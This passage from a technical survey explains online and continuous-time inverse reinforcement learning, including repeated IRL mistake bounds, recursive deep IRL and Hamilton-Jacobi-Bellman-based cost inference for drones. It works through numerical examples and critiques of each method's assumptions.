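In the two-place example, when both rewards are zero, the learner gives the café a probability of 0.5. If the person goes there and η is 0.1, the café's reward rises by 0.045 and home's falls by 0.045. Once the gap between the rewards reaches 2.44, the café's probability is 0.9. Another trip to the café then moves each reward by 0.009, while a trip home moves each by 0.081 in the opposite direction. Nine trips to the café and one trip home therefore almost cancel out, so the estimate fluctuates around the value from the batch calculation.

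The hard part is computing the slopes, because an action's value depends on the best action available afterwards, and where two actions tie for best, the maximum has a kink and no slope. Li and Burdick replace the maximum of several values q with a smooth approximation, (1/k) ln Σ exp(kq), which gets closer to the maximum as k grows. At the k = 100 they used, it overshoots a two-way tie by only 0.007. Their algorithm, Bellman gradient iteration, can then calculate each state's slope from the slopes of the states that follow, and it repeats this until the slopes stop changing. The learner never rereads old data, but each update still requires solving the whole task under the current reward. Li and Burdick prove that the method ends up close to a local optimum, which may not be the best one, so they ran it from 30 starting points in parallel.

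Li and Burdick tested the method on two simulated ten-by-ten grids, one with a reward in a single corner and one where rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects. The correlation between the learned and true rewards rose as observations came in. But they supplied 150,000 observations per grid, or 1,500 per square, far more than watching a person's mornings would provide. They also simulated a cleaning robot that watched 5,000 movements of a person at home and then concentrated on the places the person seemed to value. With a neural network for the reward, the robot used less energy than one that cleaned everywhere equally. But Li and Burdick had made the dirt match the person's true reward, so the experiment could not show whether people's favourite places are the dirtiest.

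Updating the reward after every step creates another problem when the person hasn't finished acting. If a learner compares only the steps taken so far with its own first steps, it treats the latest step as the last one. Someone who has just turned a corner on the way to a café then appears to value the corner. In *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zhu (2024) let the learner complete the journey in simulation from the person's current position, then compare it with a journey simulated from the start. Because the learner has only one unfinished journey to learn from, it also relies on a prior learned from related tasks. For rewards that are linear in their parameters, they prove that the extra prediction loss, compared with the best fixed reward in hindsight, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps.

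The person may also still be learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers agents that are still moving towards higher reward while they are observed. The observer reconstructs the reward from the points the agents pass through but cannot control which points those are.

### Updating a neural network sample by sample

Maximum entropy IRL is harder to run online when a neural network represents the cost. Its objective contains the logarithm of a sum over all possible paths, which does not split into one term per observation. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces the objective with an upper bound that does split this way. The method pairs each sample of the expert's behaviour with one from the learner's current policy, and the loss is the cost of the expert's sample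 minus the cost of the learner's.

The learner stores the network's parameters θ and a matrix P, which sets the size and direction of each step. When a new sample arrives, it computes

P_new = [(P + B)⁻¹ + H_expert − H_own]⁻¹

θ_new = θ − P_new (g_expert − g_own)

Here g is the slope of the cost with respect to the parameters, and H is its curvature. The update lowers the cost of the expert's behaviour and raises the cost of the learner's own. B is a small fixed matrix that stops P from shrinking to zero, so the learner keeps responding to new data. The scheme resembles the Kalman filter, which navigation systems use to correct a position estimate with each new reading. After each update, the learner improves its policy under the new cost.

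Ghanem and colleagues compared the method with several established ones on simulated control tasks, using one expert trajectory per task. In the scores below, 1 is the expert's level. The scores are averages over all training episodes, so they favour methods that learn quickly.

| Task | Recursive deep IRL | Best rival using batches | Best rival using one sample at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
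| MountainCar | 0.68 | 0.25 | not reported |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 0.80 | 0.80 | not reported |

The advantage is large on two tasks, small on CartPole and negligible on Hopper. Giving the rival methods one sample at a time worsened their results on CartPole but improved them on HalfCheetah. The researchers also gave every rival the same short-horizon planner that their own method used and tuned the rivals for it, so these were no longer the methods as first designed. In another simulation, a moving target inferred the reward of a radar chasing it. A radar that followed the inferred reward scored 925 on the true reward, against 423 for the best rival method.

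All these scores measure performance on the demonstrated task, not the accuracy of the learned reward. The method also needs a lot of memory and computation for large networks, because P has a row and a column for every parameter. The experiments used networks with one or two small layers. A network with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries, and Ghanem and colleagues suggest approximating the matrix.

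### Many tasks and a person who corrects

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) has the same person face a sequence of tasks, to reduce the ambiguity that a single task leaves. In each task, the person's total reward is θ + R. The task reward, R, changes from task to task, and the learner knows it. Only the person knows the intrinsic reward, θ, which is the same in every task. In parallel parking, for example, R rewards getting into the space, and θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours.

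Each round begins with a new task, which may have new transition probabilities as well as a new R. The learner proposes a policy. The person compares its value with that of the best policy under θ + R, and stays silent if the loss is within a tolerance ε. Otherwise, the proposal counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy.

In a simple example, the learner has to estimate one number, the café's intrinsic reward, which lies between −1 and 1 and is really 0.6. Home has an intrinsic reward of 0. The tolerance is 0.1, and the learner's first estimate is 0, the middle of the range. On the first day, staying home to wait for a parcel is worth 0.4, so the learner proposes staying. The person would lose 0.2 by doing so and goes to the café instead. The learner discards every value below 0 and moves its estimate to 0.5. The next day's parcel is worth 0.55, and the learner again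 proposes staying home. The proposal is still wrong, but the loss of 0.05 is within the tolerance, so the person stays silent and the estimate remains at 0.5.

With d unknown numbers, each candidate for θ is a point in d-dimensional space. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every candidate it has not ruled out, and plans as if the centre c were the truth. Let x be the vector of (discounted) shares of time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and x* the same vector for the person's policy. When the learner makes a mistake, two inequalities hold:

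(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the person lost more than ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner thought its own policy was at least as good

Subtracting the second from the first removes R:

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true reward therefore lies strictly on one side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

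The number of mistakes is limited because the volume can't shrink for ever. The new ellipsoid bulges beyond the half it encloses, so the volume falls by much less than half, but it always falls by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). For ten unknowns, that is about 4% per mistake. The starting ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d around the cube of possible rewards. No cut can remove a point within ε/2 of the truth in every coordinate, so the ellipsoid always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of the two volumes is (4√d/ε)^d. Taking logarithms gives

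number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. Tightening the tolerance ε to 0.01 raises it only to about 1,570, but increasing the number of unknowns d to 100, with ε still at 0.1, raises it to about 121,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, and the limit does not depend on the number of states.

This is a worst case, and the algorithm wastes information. On the first day of the example, the learner could have concluded that the café was worth more than 0.5, because the person preferred it to a parcel worth 0.4 by more than 0.1. The ellipsoid method used only the weaker fact that the value was above 0.

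### Can a learner make fewer mistakes?

Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any algorithm to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary tests one unknown at a time, setting R so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. In one pass through all the unknowns, the learner makes about d/2 mistakes and the remaining uncertainty about each unknown halves, so about log(1/ε) passes are possible. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, this rough count gives about 17 mistakes, far below 1,065.

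A later method, from *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026), comes close to this floor. The learner keeps a large set of weighted candidate rewards. For each action, it adds up the weights of the candidates under which that action is nearly optimal, and it takes the action with the highest total. After seeing the person's choice, it deletes the candidates under which that choice is not nearly optimal. It then doubles the weight of the remaining candidates under which its own action was not nearly optimal. For ten unknowns between −1 and 1, the guarantee allows at most 64 losses above 1/16. But that precision involves about 10¹⁸ candidates, and the chosen action need not be optimal under any single reward, so there may be no reward function to inspect. Dewasurendra gives fast exact versions only for special cases, such as rewards that depend on one parameter.

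Online inverse optimisation, a related field, has a fast method with a different kind of guarantee. The learner sees the person's choice in every round, even after a good recommendation. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) compare the learner to a junior doctor who watches a senior one choose a treatment for each patient but never hears the reasons. With the hidden weights and the options scaled to have length at most 1, they prove that their method's regret stays below 13√d however many rounds there are. Regret here is the total reward lost by following the learner's recommendations instead of the best ones. The method's computing time grows only polynomially, and no method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor.

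A person's choices are unusually informative feedback. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner given only noisy reward values cannot avoid regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Their own method is shown the best action instead, and its regret grows only logarithmically. Gupta and colleagues later achieved regret that does not grow with the number of rounds.

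The learner makes the fewest mistakes when it can design the tasks. In Amin and colleagues' method, it then needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to estimate every reward within ε, regardless of the number of states. In each state, the person can either stay for ever or leave for a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to the reward for staying. Staying shows that the intrinsic reward plus this adjustment is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. Each demonstration covers all the states at once and halves the range of possible rewards for each, so four demonstrations bring every estimate within 0.1.

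This also answers the question of scale that Boltzmann models leave open, because someone who gives up 0.4 for the café shows how much the café is worth in units of R. However, the learner must know R in the person's own units, and nobody can turn a person's life into a series of stay-or-leave choices where the amount given up is known.

### Good behaviour without knowing the reward

If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may behave well forever without finding θ. In the extreme case, the same task returns every day, and the learner can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues prove that two intrinsic rewards lead to the same behaviour across all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. Varied tasks can therefore remove almost all the ambiguity in principle, but someone has to supply them. They also show that if no possible task could produce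 another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ in every coordinate. A run of successes doesn't establish that condition, since the next task may be of a new kind.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only R. The learner can then identify θ if the available policies differ enough in every direction of the feature space. For example, if every policy spends the same share of time near pedestrians, the learner can't find out how much the person cares about pedestrians, whatever R it chooses.

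All of this assumes that the person can judge and demonstrate complete policies. In a more realistic version, the learner acts and the person objects to any action that lowers long-run value by more than ε. The person then shows what to do from that state onwards. A demonstration from the beginning could miss the problem, because a good driver may never get into the position that needed correcting. Since a single demonstration depends partly on luck, the learner collects a batch of corrections before each cut. The limit on mistakes now grows roughly with d²/ε², so making the tolerance ten times tighter can lead to a hundred times as many mistakes.

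### When one mistake is serious

A limit of 1,065 mistakes is reassuring for a coffee machine but useless for a car, because it counts a scratched bumper and a pedestrian's death as one mistake each. The worst mistake may also come after a million tasks without incident. Gupta and colleagues' guarantee takes the size of mistakes into account, but it doesn't rule out disasters. With ten unknowns it allows a total loss of about 41, and the worst possible recommendation adds 2 to the loss, so the system could make 20 of them.

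In the main version of repeated IRL, the learner only proposes a policy. If the person checks each proposal before it is carried out, a mistake harms nobody and only requires the person to give a demonstration. But the person must keep checking indefinitely, because the learner has no general way to tell that it has made its last mistake. Amin and colleagues defend this demand by noting that the person need only give a yes-or-no verdict, and that a flaw the person fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That convention is reasonable for measuring satisfaction, but as a measure of safety it leaves out the harms that people are worst at spotting.

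The reward scale also creates a difficulty. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, so if a fatal crash counts as −1, boxing in a neighbour might count as −0.001. With ε = 0.1, a car could box in the neighbours every day without making a mistake in the formal sense. Setting ε to 0.0005 would count this as a mistake, but it would also raise the limit to about 2,230.

The guarantee also holds only if θ is the same in every task. A driver would have to care about courtesy exactly as much on the way to hospital as on a Sunday outing, unless R accounts for the whole difference. If the person's priorities change, earlier cuts may already have excluded the value of θ that describes the new priorities.

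Demonstrations also have to be optimal, because a single bad one can make the learner permanently rule out the true reward. In the café example, the learner has narrowed the café's value to between 0 and 1 and estimates 0.5. A parcel worth 0.3 is due, and the learner correctly proposes the café. If the person absent-mindedly objects and stays at home, the learner discards every value above 0.5, including the true value of 0.6, and no later observation can restore it.

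Newer methods allow for the person's mistakes. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, Sakaue (2026) lets the person lose a total of D through poor choices. The learner's regret relative to what the person actually did is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)√D. If the person loses 0.01 per task, D reaches 10,000 after a million tasks, but its square root is only 100, so the learner's average shortfall against the person shrinks towards zero. This guarantees that the learner does about as well as the person by the person's own standards, but not that it does better, because the benchmark includes the person's mistakes.

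## How does this work for systems that move continuously?

The methods so far treat behaviour as a series of separate choices, such as café or office. A person flying a drone adjusts the controls continuously, and the drone's position and speed change smoothly in response. Control engineers describe such systems with differential equations and assume that the pilot minimises a cost. This makes one part of the inference easier, because if the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, the learner can often find the weights by solving linear equations. It then doesn't have to compute the best policy for a guessed cost, which Li and Burdick's learner had to do after every observation.

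### A drone in one dimension

Suppose a pilot is trying to hold a drone above a mark on the ground. Let x be the drone's position in metres, with the mark at zero, and let ẋ be the rate at which x changes. The pilot directly controls the drone's velocity, u, so the dynamics are

ẋ = u

Being off the mark costs the pilot qx² per second, and moving the drone costs ru² per second. The learner wants to know the weights q and r. The pilot's total cost is an integral over time:

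J = ∫₀^∞ (qx² + ru²) dt

The integral needs no discount factor, because both terms fade away as the drone settles over the mark.

The value function V(x) now stands for the lowest total cost the pilot can achieve from x onwards. In a short time dt, the pilot pays (qx² + ru²) dt, and the cost still to come changes by V′(x)ẋ dt, where V′ is the slope of V. If the pilot is acting optimally, the two amounts cancel, because whatever the pilot pays now no longer has to be paid later. A worse control makes their sum positive. This condition is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

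0 = min_u [qx² + ru² + V′(x)ẋ]

For this drone, the value function has the form V(x) = vx². The bracket is then qx² + ru² + 2vxu, which is smallest at u = −(v/r)x. Putting this back into the equation gives v = √(qr), so the best control is

u = −√(q/r) x

If the learner observes that the pilot always applies u = −3x, then q/r must be 9. The weights could be q = 9 and r = 1, or q = 18 and r = 2. With q = 9 and r = 1, a pilot who starts one metre from the mark incurs a total penalty of 3. The total would be 3.25 if the pilot reacted less strongly, with u = −2x, and 3.125 if the pilot reacted more strongly, with u = −4x. Doubling both weights doubles all three totals, so u = −3x is still best. The learner can therefore infer how much the pilot cares about accuracy relative to effort, but not the absolute weight of either.

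### From an optimality equation to linear equations

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down a formula for the value function. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar (2018), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems*, therefore treat it as a second unknown and estimate it together with the cost. They write both as weighted sums of features chosen in advance:

cost = w_Q·σ_Q(x) + ru²

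V(x) = w_V·σ_V(x)

Here σ_Q and σ_V are the lists of features, and w_Q and w_V are their unknown weights. For any guess at the weights, the learner can put the observed state and control into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation and see how far the result is from zero. This amount is the inverse Bellman error:

δ = w_V·∇σ_V(x)ẋ + w_Q·σ_Q(x) + ru²

The term ∇σ_V(x)ẋ is the rate at which each value feature changes. Every unknown weight is multiplied by a number the learner can calculate, so the error is linear in the weights.

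For the drone at x = 1, with u = −3, the error is q + 9r − 6v. At any other position, this expression is multiplied by x², so watching the drone for longer yields no new equation. The true weights q = 9, r = 1 and v = 3 make the error zero, but so do q = 3, r = 1 and v = 2. Under these wrong weights, the pilot's best control would be u = −1.73x. The error is still zero because 2 is the correct total cost, under the same weights, of following u = −3x from one metre away. A zero error shows that the value function adds up the costs of a controller correctly, whether or not that controller is optimal.

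The learner therefore needs a second equation, which states that the pilot could not do better with a slightly different control. At the minimum, the slope of the bracket with respect to u is zero:

2ru + g(x)V′(x) = 0

Here g(x) measures how strongly the control affects the motion, and equals 1 for the drone. Setting u = −3x gives v = 3r, and the error equation then gives q = 9r.

Both equations still hold if every weight is zero, the degenerate solution from earlier. They also hold if all the weights are multiplied by the same number, even a negative one. Self and colleagues deal with this by fixing one control weight in advance. With r = 1, the only solution left is v = 3 and q = 9. The choice of 1 is a convention, like the scale in the Boltzmann models.

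### Which observations to keep

A system with more states has more unknown weights, so the learner needs observations from different states to find them. It keeps these in a history stack, a small store of selected past moments. Each stored moment supplies one row of numbers from the inverse Bellman error and one from each control equation. The learner then computes the weights by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

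W = −(ΣᵀΣ)⁻¹Σᵀb

W is the list of unknown weights, Σ contains the numbers that multiply them, and b contains the terms with the fixed weight. The inverse exists only if the stack holds at least as many independent equations as unknown weights. The observed motion must be varied enough to provide these equations, a requirement control engineers call excitation.

When the stack is full, the learner swaps in a new observation only if this makes the equations better conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data change the solution less. Without this rule, if a drone spends most of its time hovering near its target position, hundreds of almost identical observations could replace the few informative ones.

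The inverse Bellman error also requires ẋ, which for most vehicles includes acceleration, and acceleration is hard to measure well. The learner therefore predicts acceleration from a model of the dynamics while estimating the model's unknown parameters. To estimate them, it integrates the equation of motion twice over short windows, which replaces the accelerations with differences between recorded positions. It then adjusts the parameters until the model accounts for those differences.

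Early estimates of the dynamics are poor, and the stack entries that the learner computes from them don't improve as the estimates do. Self and colleagues solve this by having the learner purge the stack. The learner keeps checking how well its model predicts recent changes in velocity. Once the prediction error is lower than the errors recorded with all the stored entries, and the equations are well enough conditioned, it empties the stack and starts again. It holds the cost weights at their last values until the stack is full.

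The error in the weights provably shrinks over time to a level determined by how well the chosen features can represent the value function. The proof assumes that the estimates of the dynamics converge and that the learner can keep refilling the stack with varied data.

### A nonlinear test

Self and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = f₁x₁(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + f₂x₁²/(1 + 25x₁²) + f₃x₂ + 3u

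The true parameters are f₁ = −1, f₂ = −5/2 and f₃ = 4, which the learner doesn't know. The agent minimises the integral of x₂² + u², so it cares about moving slowly and using little control, and has no preferred position. Its optimal control is u = −3x₂, and its value function is

V = x₁²(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + x₂²

Substituting these into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation confirms that they solve it. The rate of change of V has one part from the changing position and one from the changing velocity, and the running cost makes a third term:

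- position: 2x₁x₂(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) + 5x₁²x₂/(1 + 25x₁²)
- velocity: −2x₁x₂(π/2 + arctan 5x₁) − 5x₁²x₂/(1 + 25x₁²) − 10x₂²
- running cost: x₂² + (−3x₂)² = 10x₂²

The terms add up to zero in every state. The control equation also holds, because 2u + 3 × 2x₂ is zero when u = −3x₂.

With the weight on u² fixed at 1, the learner has five weights to find. Two are the cost weights q₁ and q₂ on x₁² and x₂². The other three, v₁, v₂ and v₃, belong to the value features x₁², x₁² arctan 5x₁ and x₂². The control equation gives v₃ = 1 at any moment when the agent is moving. If the learner has the right dynamics, the inverse Bellman error then reduces to

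2(v₁ − π/2)x₁x₂ + (v₂ − 1)[2x₁x₂ arctan 5x₁ + 5x₁²x₂/(1 + 25x₁²)] + q₁x₁² + (q₂ − 1)x₂²

When x₁ is zero, only the last term remains, so the observation determines only q₂. When the agent is momentarily at rest, only q₁x₁² remains. To find all the weights, the learner needs observations at various combinations of position and velocity. The only solution is then the true one, q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1.

The same equation shows why purging matters. Suppose the learner's estimate of f₃ is still 3 when the true value is 4. The velocity line then contains −12x₂² instead of −10x₂², and the learner has to set q₂ to 3 to make the terms cancel. A 25% error in one parameter of the dynamics therefore triples the inferred cost of moving.

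In the simulation, the estimates of all three dynamics parameters and of the cost and value weights converged to their true values. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. The agent was exactly optimal, the measurements had no noise, and the learner started with a prerecorded history stack, so it did not gather all its data while watching the agent. Most importantly, the learner had the right features, including x₁² arctan 5x₁, which nobody would choose without already knowing the answer. With more general features, such as polynomials, the learner can only approximate the value function, and the proof does not rule out that error carrying over into the cost weights.

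### When the demonstrator settles down

A good controller soon brings the system to rest, and then every new observation is close to zero. A more skilled demonstrator therefore leaves the learner less time to collect useful data. Purging makes this worse, because by the time the learner has a good model and empties its stack, there may be no useful data left to refill it.

One way around this is to ask the demonstrator. *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (Kamalapurkar, 2018) does so with a method for linear systems, the forerunner of the nonlinear method. The learner measures only positions and controls, and estimates the velocities along with the unknown dynamics. The method was intended for fleets of drones in which people fly a few and the rest have to work out the current task.

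In the simulation, an agent with two position coordinates and two controls minimised a cost with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on its states and 20 and 10 on its controls. The learner started with only the weight of 20. At each time step, it picked a random state and queried the control the agent would apply there. The estimation errors fell towards zero, but the learner was no longer relying on observation alone. It needed an answer at every time step, which a simulated agent can provide but a human pilot could not.

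*Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (Self, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020) removes the need to query the demonstrator. The learner first uses the recorded motion to estimate the demonstrator's controller, the rule that turns states into controls. It then queries this estimate at random states and computes the cost function from the controls it returns. For the one-dimensional drone, a single observation of u = −3 at x = 1 determines k in a controller of the form u = −kx, so the learner can calculate what the pilot would do two metres away.

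They tested this on a simulated agent that had to follow a moving target. Its cost was e₁² + e₂² + 10μ², where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in position and velocity and μ is the corrective control. The cost estimates converged to the true weights with the queries but hardly changed without them, because the agent had almost caught up with the target by the time the learner purged its stack.

The artificial data contain no new information about the demonstrator. They help when the controller is simpler than the cost and value function together. In this test, the controller had two unknown parameters, while the cost and value function had five. The method also assumes that the fitted controller correctly predicts what the demonstrator would do in states it never visited. That assumption is safe for a simulated agent whose controller is linear. A human pilot, however, might correct small errors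 gently and panic at large ones, and the learner would then compute a cost from reactions the pilot would not have.

### Wind and missing measurements

A gust of wind can make a good pilot's flight path look badly chosen. Suppose the drone is at x = 1 and the pilot applies u = −3 as usual, but the wind slows the drone by one metre per second, to a velocity of −2. A learner that puts the observed velocity into the inverse Bellman error, with r = 1 and v = 3, gets q + 9 − 12 = 0, which gives q = 3 when the true value is 9.

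*Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) treats the learner as a vehicle moving close to the demonstrator, with the same wind acting on both. The learner's own dynamics are known, so it can attribute any unexplained part of its motion to the wind. It then allows for that wind when it estimates the demonstrator's dynamics, and computes the demonstrator's cost function from the corrected model. The method no longer assumes that nothing disturbs the demonstrator, but it does assume that both vehicles experience an identical disturbance and that the kind of disturbance is known in advance.

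The simulation used the same nonlinear agent as before, with an added force that oscillated about once every six seconds. The estimates of the force, the dynamics and the cost weights all converged. The method corrects only for outside forces. It still requires the pilot to apply the control that would be optimal in still air, so a pilot who misjudges the distance to the mark will mislead the estimates as much as before.

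Measurements may also be incomplete. A camera may show where a drone is but not how fast it is turning. *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Self, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) treats the cost weights as extra system states that never change. Observers, which engineers already use to estimate hidden states from partial measurements, can then estimate the weights too. The method works for any linear system whose hidden states can in principle be worked out from the measurements, but the learner has to know the dynamics.

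One design, the memoryless observer, uses only the current measurement, so it needs persistent excitation: the motion must be sufficiently varied in every time window of some fixed length. If the motion stops being informative, the observer's estimates may become unstable. A second design, the history stack observer, also uses stored measurements. If the motion is varied enough just once, this observer's errors stay bounded from then on, and they go to zero if informative data keep arriving. In simulations without noise, both designs found the weights, but the memoryless one took much longer.

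They then added random noise to the measurements and controls and ran 50 simulations at each noise level. The percentages below are the average error per weight once the estimates had settled.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Earlier recursive method | History stack observer | History stack observer with Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 14% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 110% | 29% | 28% |

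The earlier method, from the work on limited data and disturbances, failed at the highest noise level. The new methods did much better, but an error of 28% is still large, especially under such easy conditions. To keep the motion varied, the simulated agent added a known signal to its optimal control. One component of the signal swung between −36 and 36, which was much larger than even the strongest noise. To provide similar data, a real pilot would have to keep moving the controls back and forth.

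### Learning without a model

All these methods require a model of the dynamics, whether someone supplies it or the learner estimates it. They also fail when a problem has several solutions besides rescaled versions of the true cost. In the target-following test, for example, allowing an e₁e₂ term in the cost would leave the learner with one more unknown weight than independent equations, however long it watched.

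*Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Jabbari Asl and Uchibe, 2025) avoids both difficulties by estimating the control weights first and the state weights second. The learner runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the system once, with an arbitrary cost, to get an initial controller and value function. It then adjusts the control weights and the value function in small steps until its controls match the expert's at the recorded states. Finally, it holds the control weights and value function fixed and uses the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation to solve for the state weights. This solution is unique if the recording is varied enough, because only the state weights are still unknown.

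The learner never runs the intermediate controllers on the real system, so an unstable one does no harm. But the search can get stuck or produce an invalid cost function, and then it has to start again from a different guess. The method processes a finished recording, so it is not online in the sense of updating with every observation. It needs no model, but someone has to choose suitable features for the value function and for how the control acts on the system.

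The two-stage method finds a cost that explains the behaviour, which need not be the expert's own. In one simulation, the expert minimised x₁² + x₂² + u². The learner had fixed the weight on u² at 0.8, so on its scale the true state cost was 0.8x₁² + 0.8x₂². It found

0.53x₁² + 0.27x₁x₂ + 0.80x₂²

Recomputing the best controller from this cost gave coefficients within 0.0003 of the expert's, although the weight on x₁² was a third too low and the cost contained a term that the expert's did not. The wrong weight came from the learner's starting guess, 0.5x₁² + 1.5x₂². The learner used the expert's behaviour to correct the weight on x₂², but that behaviour contains no information about the weight on x₁², which hardly moved from 0.5. A designer who took the learned cost as a description of the expert's priorities would be partly mistaken, because some of it comes from the initial guess.

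Jabbari Asl and Uchibe also simulated the rotation of a four-rotor drone with six states and three controls. In MATLAB, every coefficient of the controller computed from the estimated cost was within 0.006 of the expert's. They got similar results in MuJoCo, a more realistic physics simulator. In a separate linear example, they added errors of up to 3% to the measurements and up to 10% to the assumed effect of the controls. Their method was about as sensitive to these errors as a model-based method from Kamalapurkar's group. None of the tests used a physical drone or a human expert.

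### Noise that more data cannot remove

Random measurement errors bias the inferred cost, and more observations only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the learner estimates the pilot's reaction by fitting a line through noisy positions and exact controls. If the average of x² is 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the average of the squared measurements is 1.25. The fitted line is too shallow by that factor, with a slope of −2.4 instead of −3. The learner therefore infers that q/r is 2.4², or 5.76, when the true value is 9.

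If the learner knows the noise variance, it can subtract 0.25 from the average and recover the correct slope. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, extend this correction to the averages of higher powers and products of the states and controls. Their method uses discrete time steps and a discount factor, and allows random dynamics. The learner has to know the dynamics and the noise distribution, which can come from the sensors' calibration.

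From the corrected averages, the learner looks for a cost and a value function V that make the following quantity as small as possible on average along the expert's path:

ψ(x, u) = cost(x, u) + αE[V(next state)] − V(x)

Here α is the discount factor, and the expression is the discrete-time counterpart of the inverse Bellman error. The learner also requires ψ to be at least zero for every state and control, including those it never observed. This requirement replaces the control equation, because it means no alternative control would have a lower cost. To exclude a cost that is zero everywhere, the learner requires the integral of ψ over all states and controls to be at least 1. The resulting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

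Wang and colleagues prove that the average of ψ along the expert's path goes to zero as the number of recorded paths and the degree of the polynomials representing V and ψ increase. In the limit, the expert's behaviour is therefore optimal under the estimated cost. The theorem does not establish that the weights approach the expert's own, and if several costs explain the behaviour, the learner may settle on any of them. The theorem also assumes that the recordings cover every state the expert would visit with more than negligible probability.

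Their main numerical example was a linear system with two states and one control, all limited to values between −1 and 1. They generated 100 random cost functions and, for each, 256 short paths with a noise of 0.05 on every measurement. After rescaling the three cost weights to a vector of length 1, they found average errors of 0.0004 and −0.0005 in the two state weights, with standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. They also simulated a heater whose losses rise steeply with temperature. In both examples, the learner was given the exact distribution of the noise. A learner that used a variance of 0.15 for the pilot's drone, instead of the true 0.25, would have estimated the slope at about −2.7 and q/r at about 7.4, and again no amount of data would have corrected the error.

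## Can these methods follow a person whose goal changes?

Every method in the last section assumes that the demonstrator has one fixed cost function. Under that assumption, a longer record helps because random errors average out. If the person's goal changes partway through, the old data still reduce random error in the estimate, but they reflect a goal the person no longer has.

### What happens to an average

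Suppose the pilot holding a drone above a mark applies u = −3x for one minute, so q/r is 9. The pilot then relaxes and applies u = −2x for the next minute, and the true ratio falls to 4. If the learner fits a single gain to both minutes and weights them equally, it gets 2.5. The inferred ratio is 2.5², or 6.25, which doesn't match the pilot's goal in either minute.

A learner that solves the equations from its history stack, the small store of past observations, makes a similar mistake. With r fixed at 1, the control equation gives v = 3 in the first minute and v = 2 in the second, so the least-squares estimate is v = 2.5. At x = 1, the inverse Bellman error is then q + 9 − 15 in the first minute and q + 4 − 10 in the second. Setting q = 6 makes both zero, so the inverse Bellman error does not reveal the change. The change shows up only in the control equation, which is off by 1 in each minute,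 in opposite directions.

Using only recent data can help the learner follow a change, but it makes the estimate noisier. Suppose each second of observation gives the pilot's gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging over the last n seconds reduces the error to 0.5/√n, but the average then includes old data until n seconds after a change.

| Window and lag | Random error in the gain | Typical range of q/r when the truth is 4 |
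|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.25 | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| 25 seconds | 0.10 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| 100 seconds | 0.05 | 3.8 to 4.2 |

Halving the random error takes a window four times as long, which also increases the lag. The best window length depends on how often the person's goal changes. If the pilot's goal changes every minute, the 100-second window is useless because it always mixes data from at least two goals.

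### Forgetting, purging and detecting

The learner can also phase out old data gradually by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. If the fraction is 0.1 and there is one observation per second, the learner takes 22 seconds to remove 90% of the old gain's influence, and its estimate keeps fluctuating by about 0.11. Lowering the fraction to 0.01 reduces the fluctuation to about 0.04, but removing the same share of the old gain's influence then takes nearly four minutes.

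*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* uses a constant step size so that its estimate can follow a changing reward. Its analysis covers a reward that jumps from time to time according to a Markov chain, with no information about that chain built into the algorithm. Ghanem and colleagues' recursive method also keeps responding to new data, although they assume that the expert's unknown cost is fixed.

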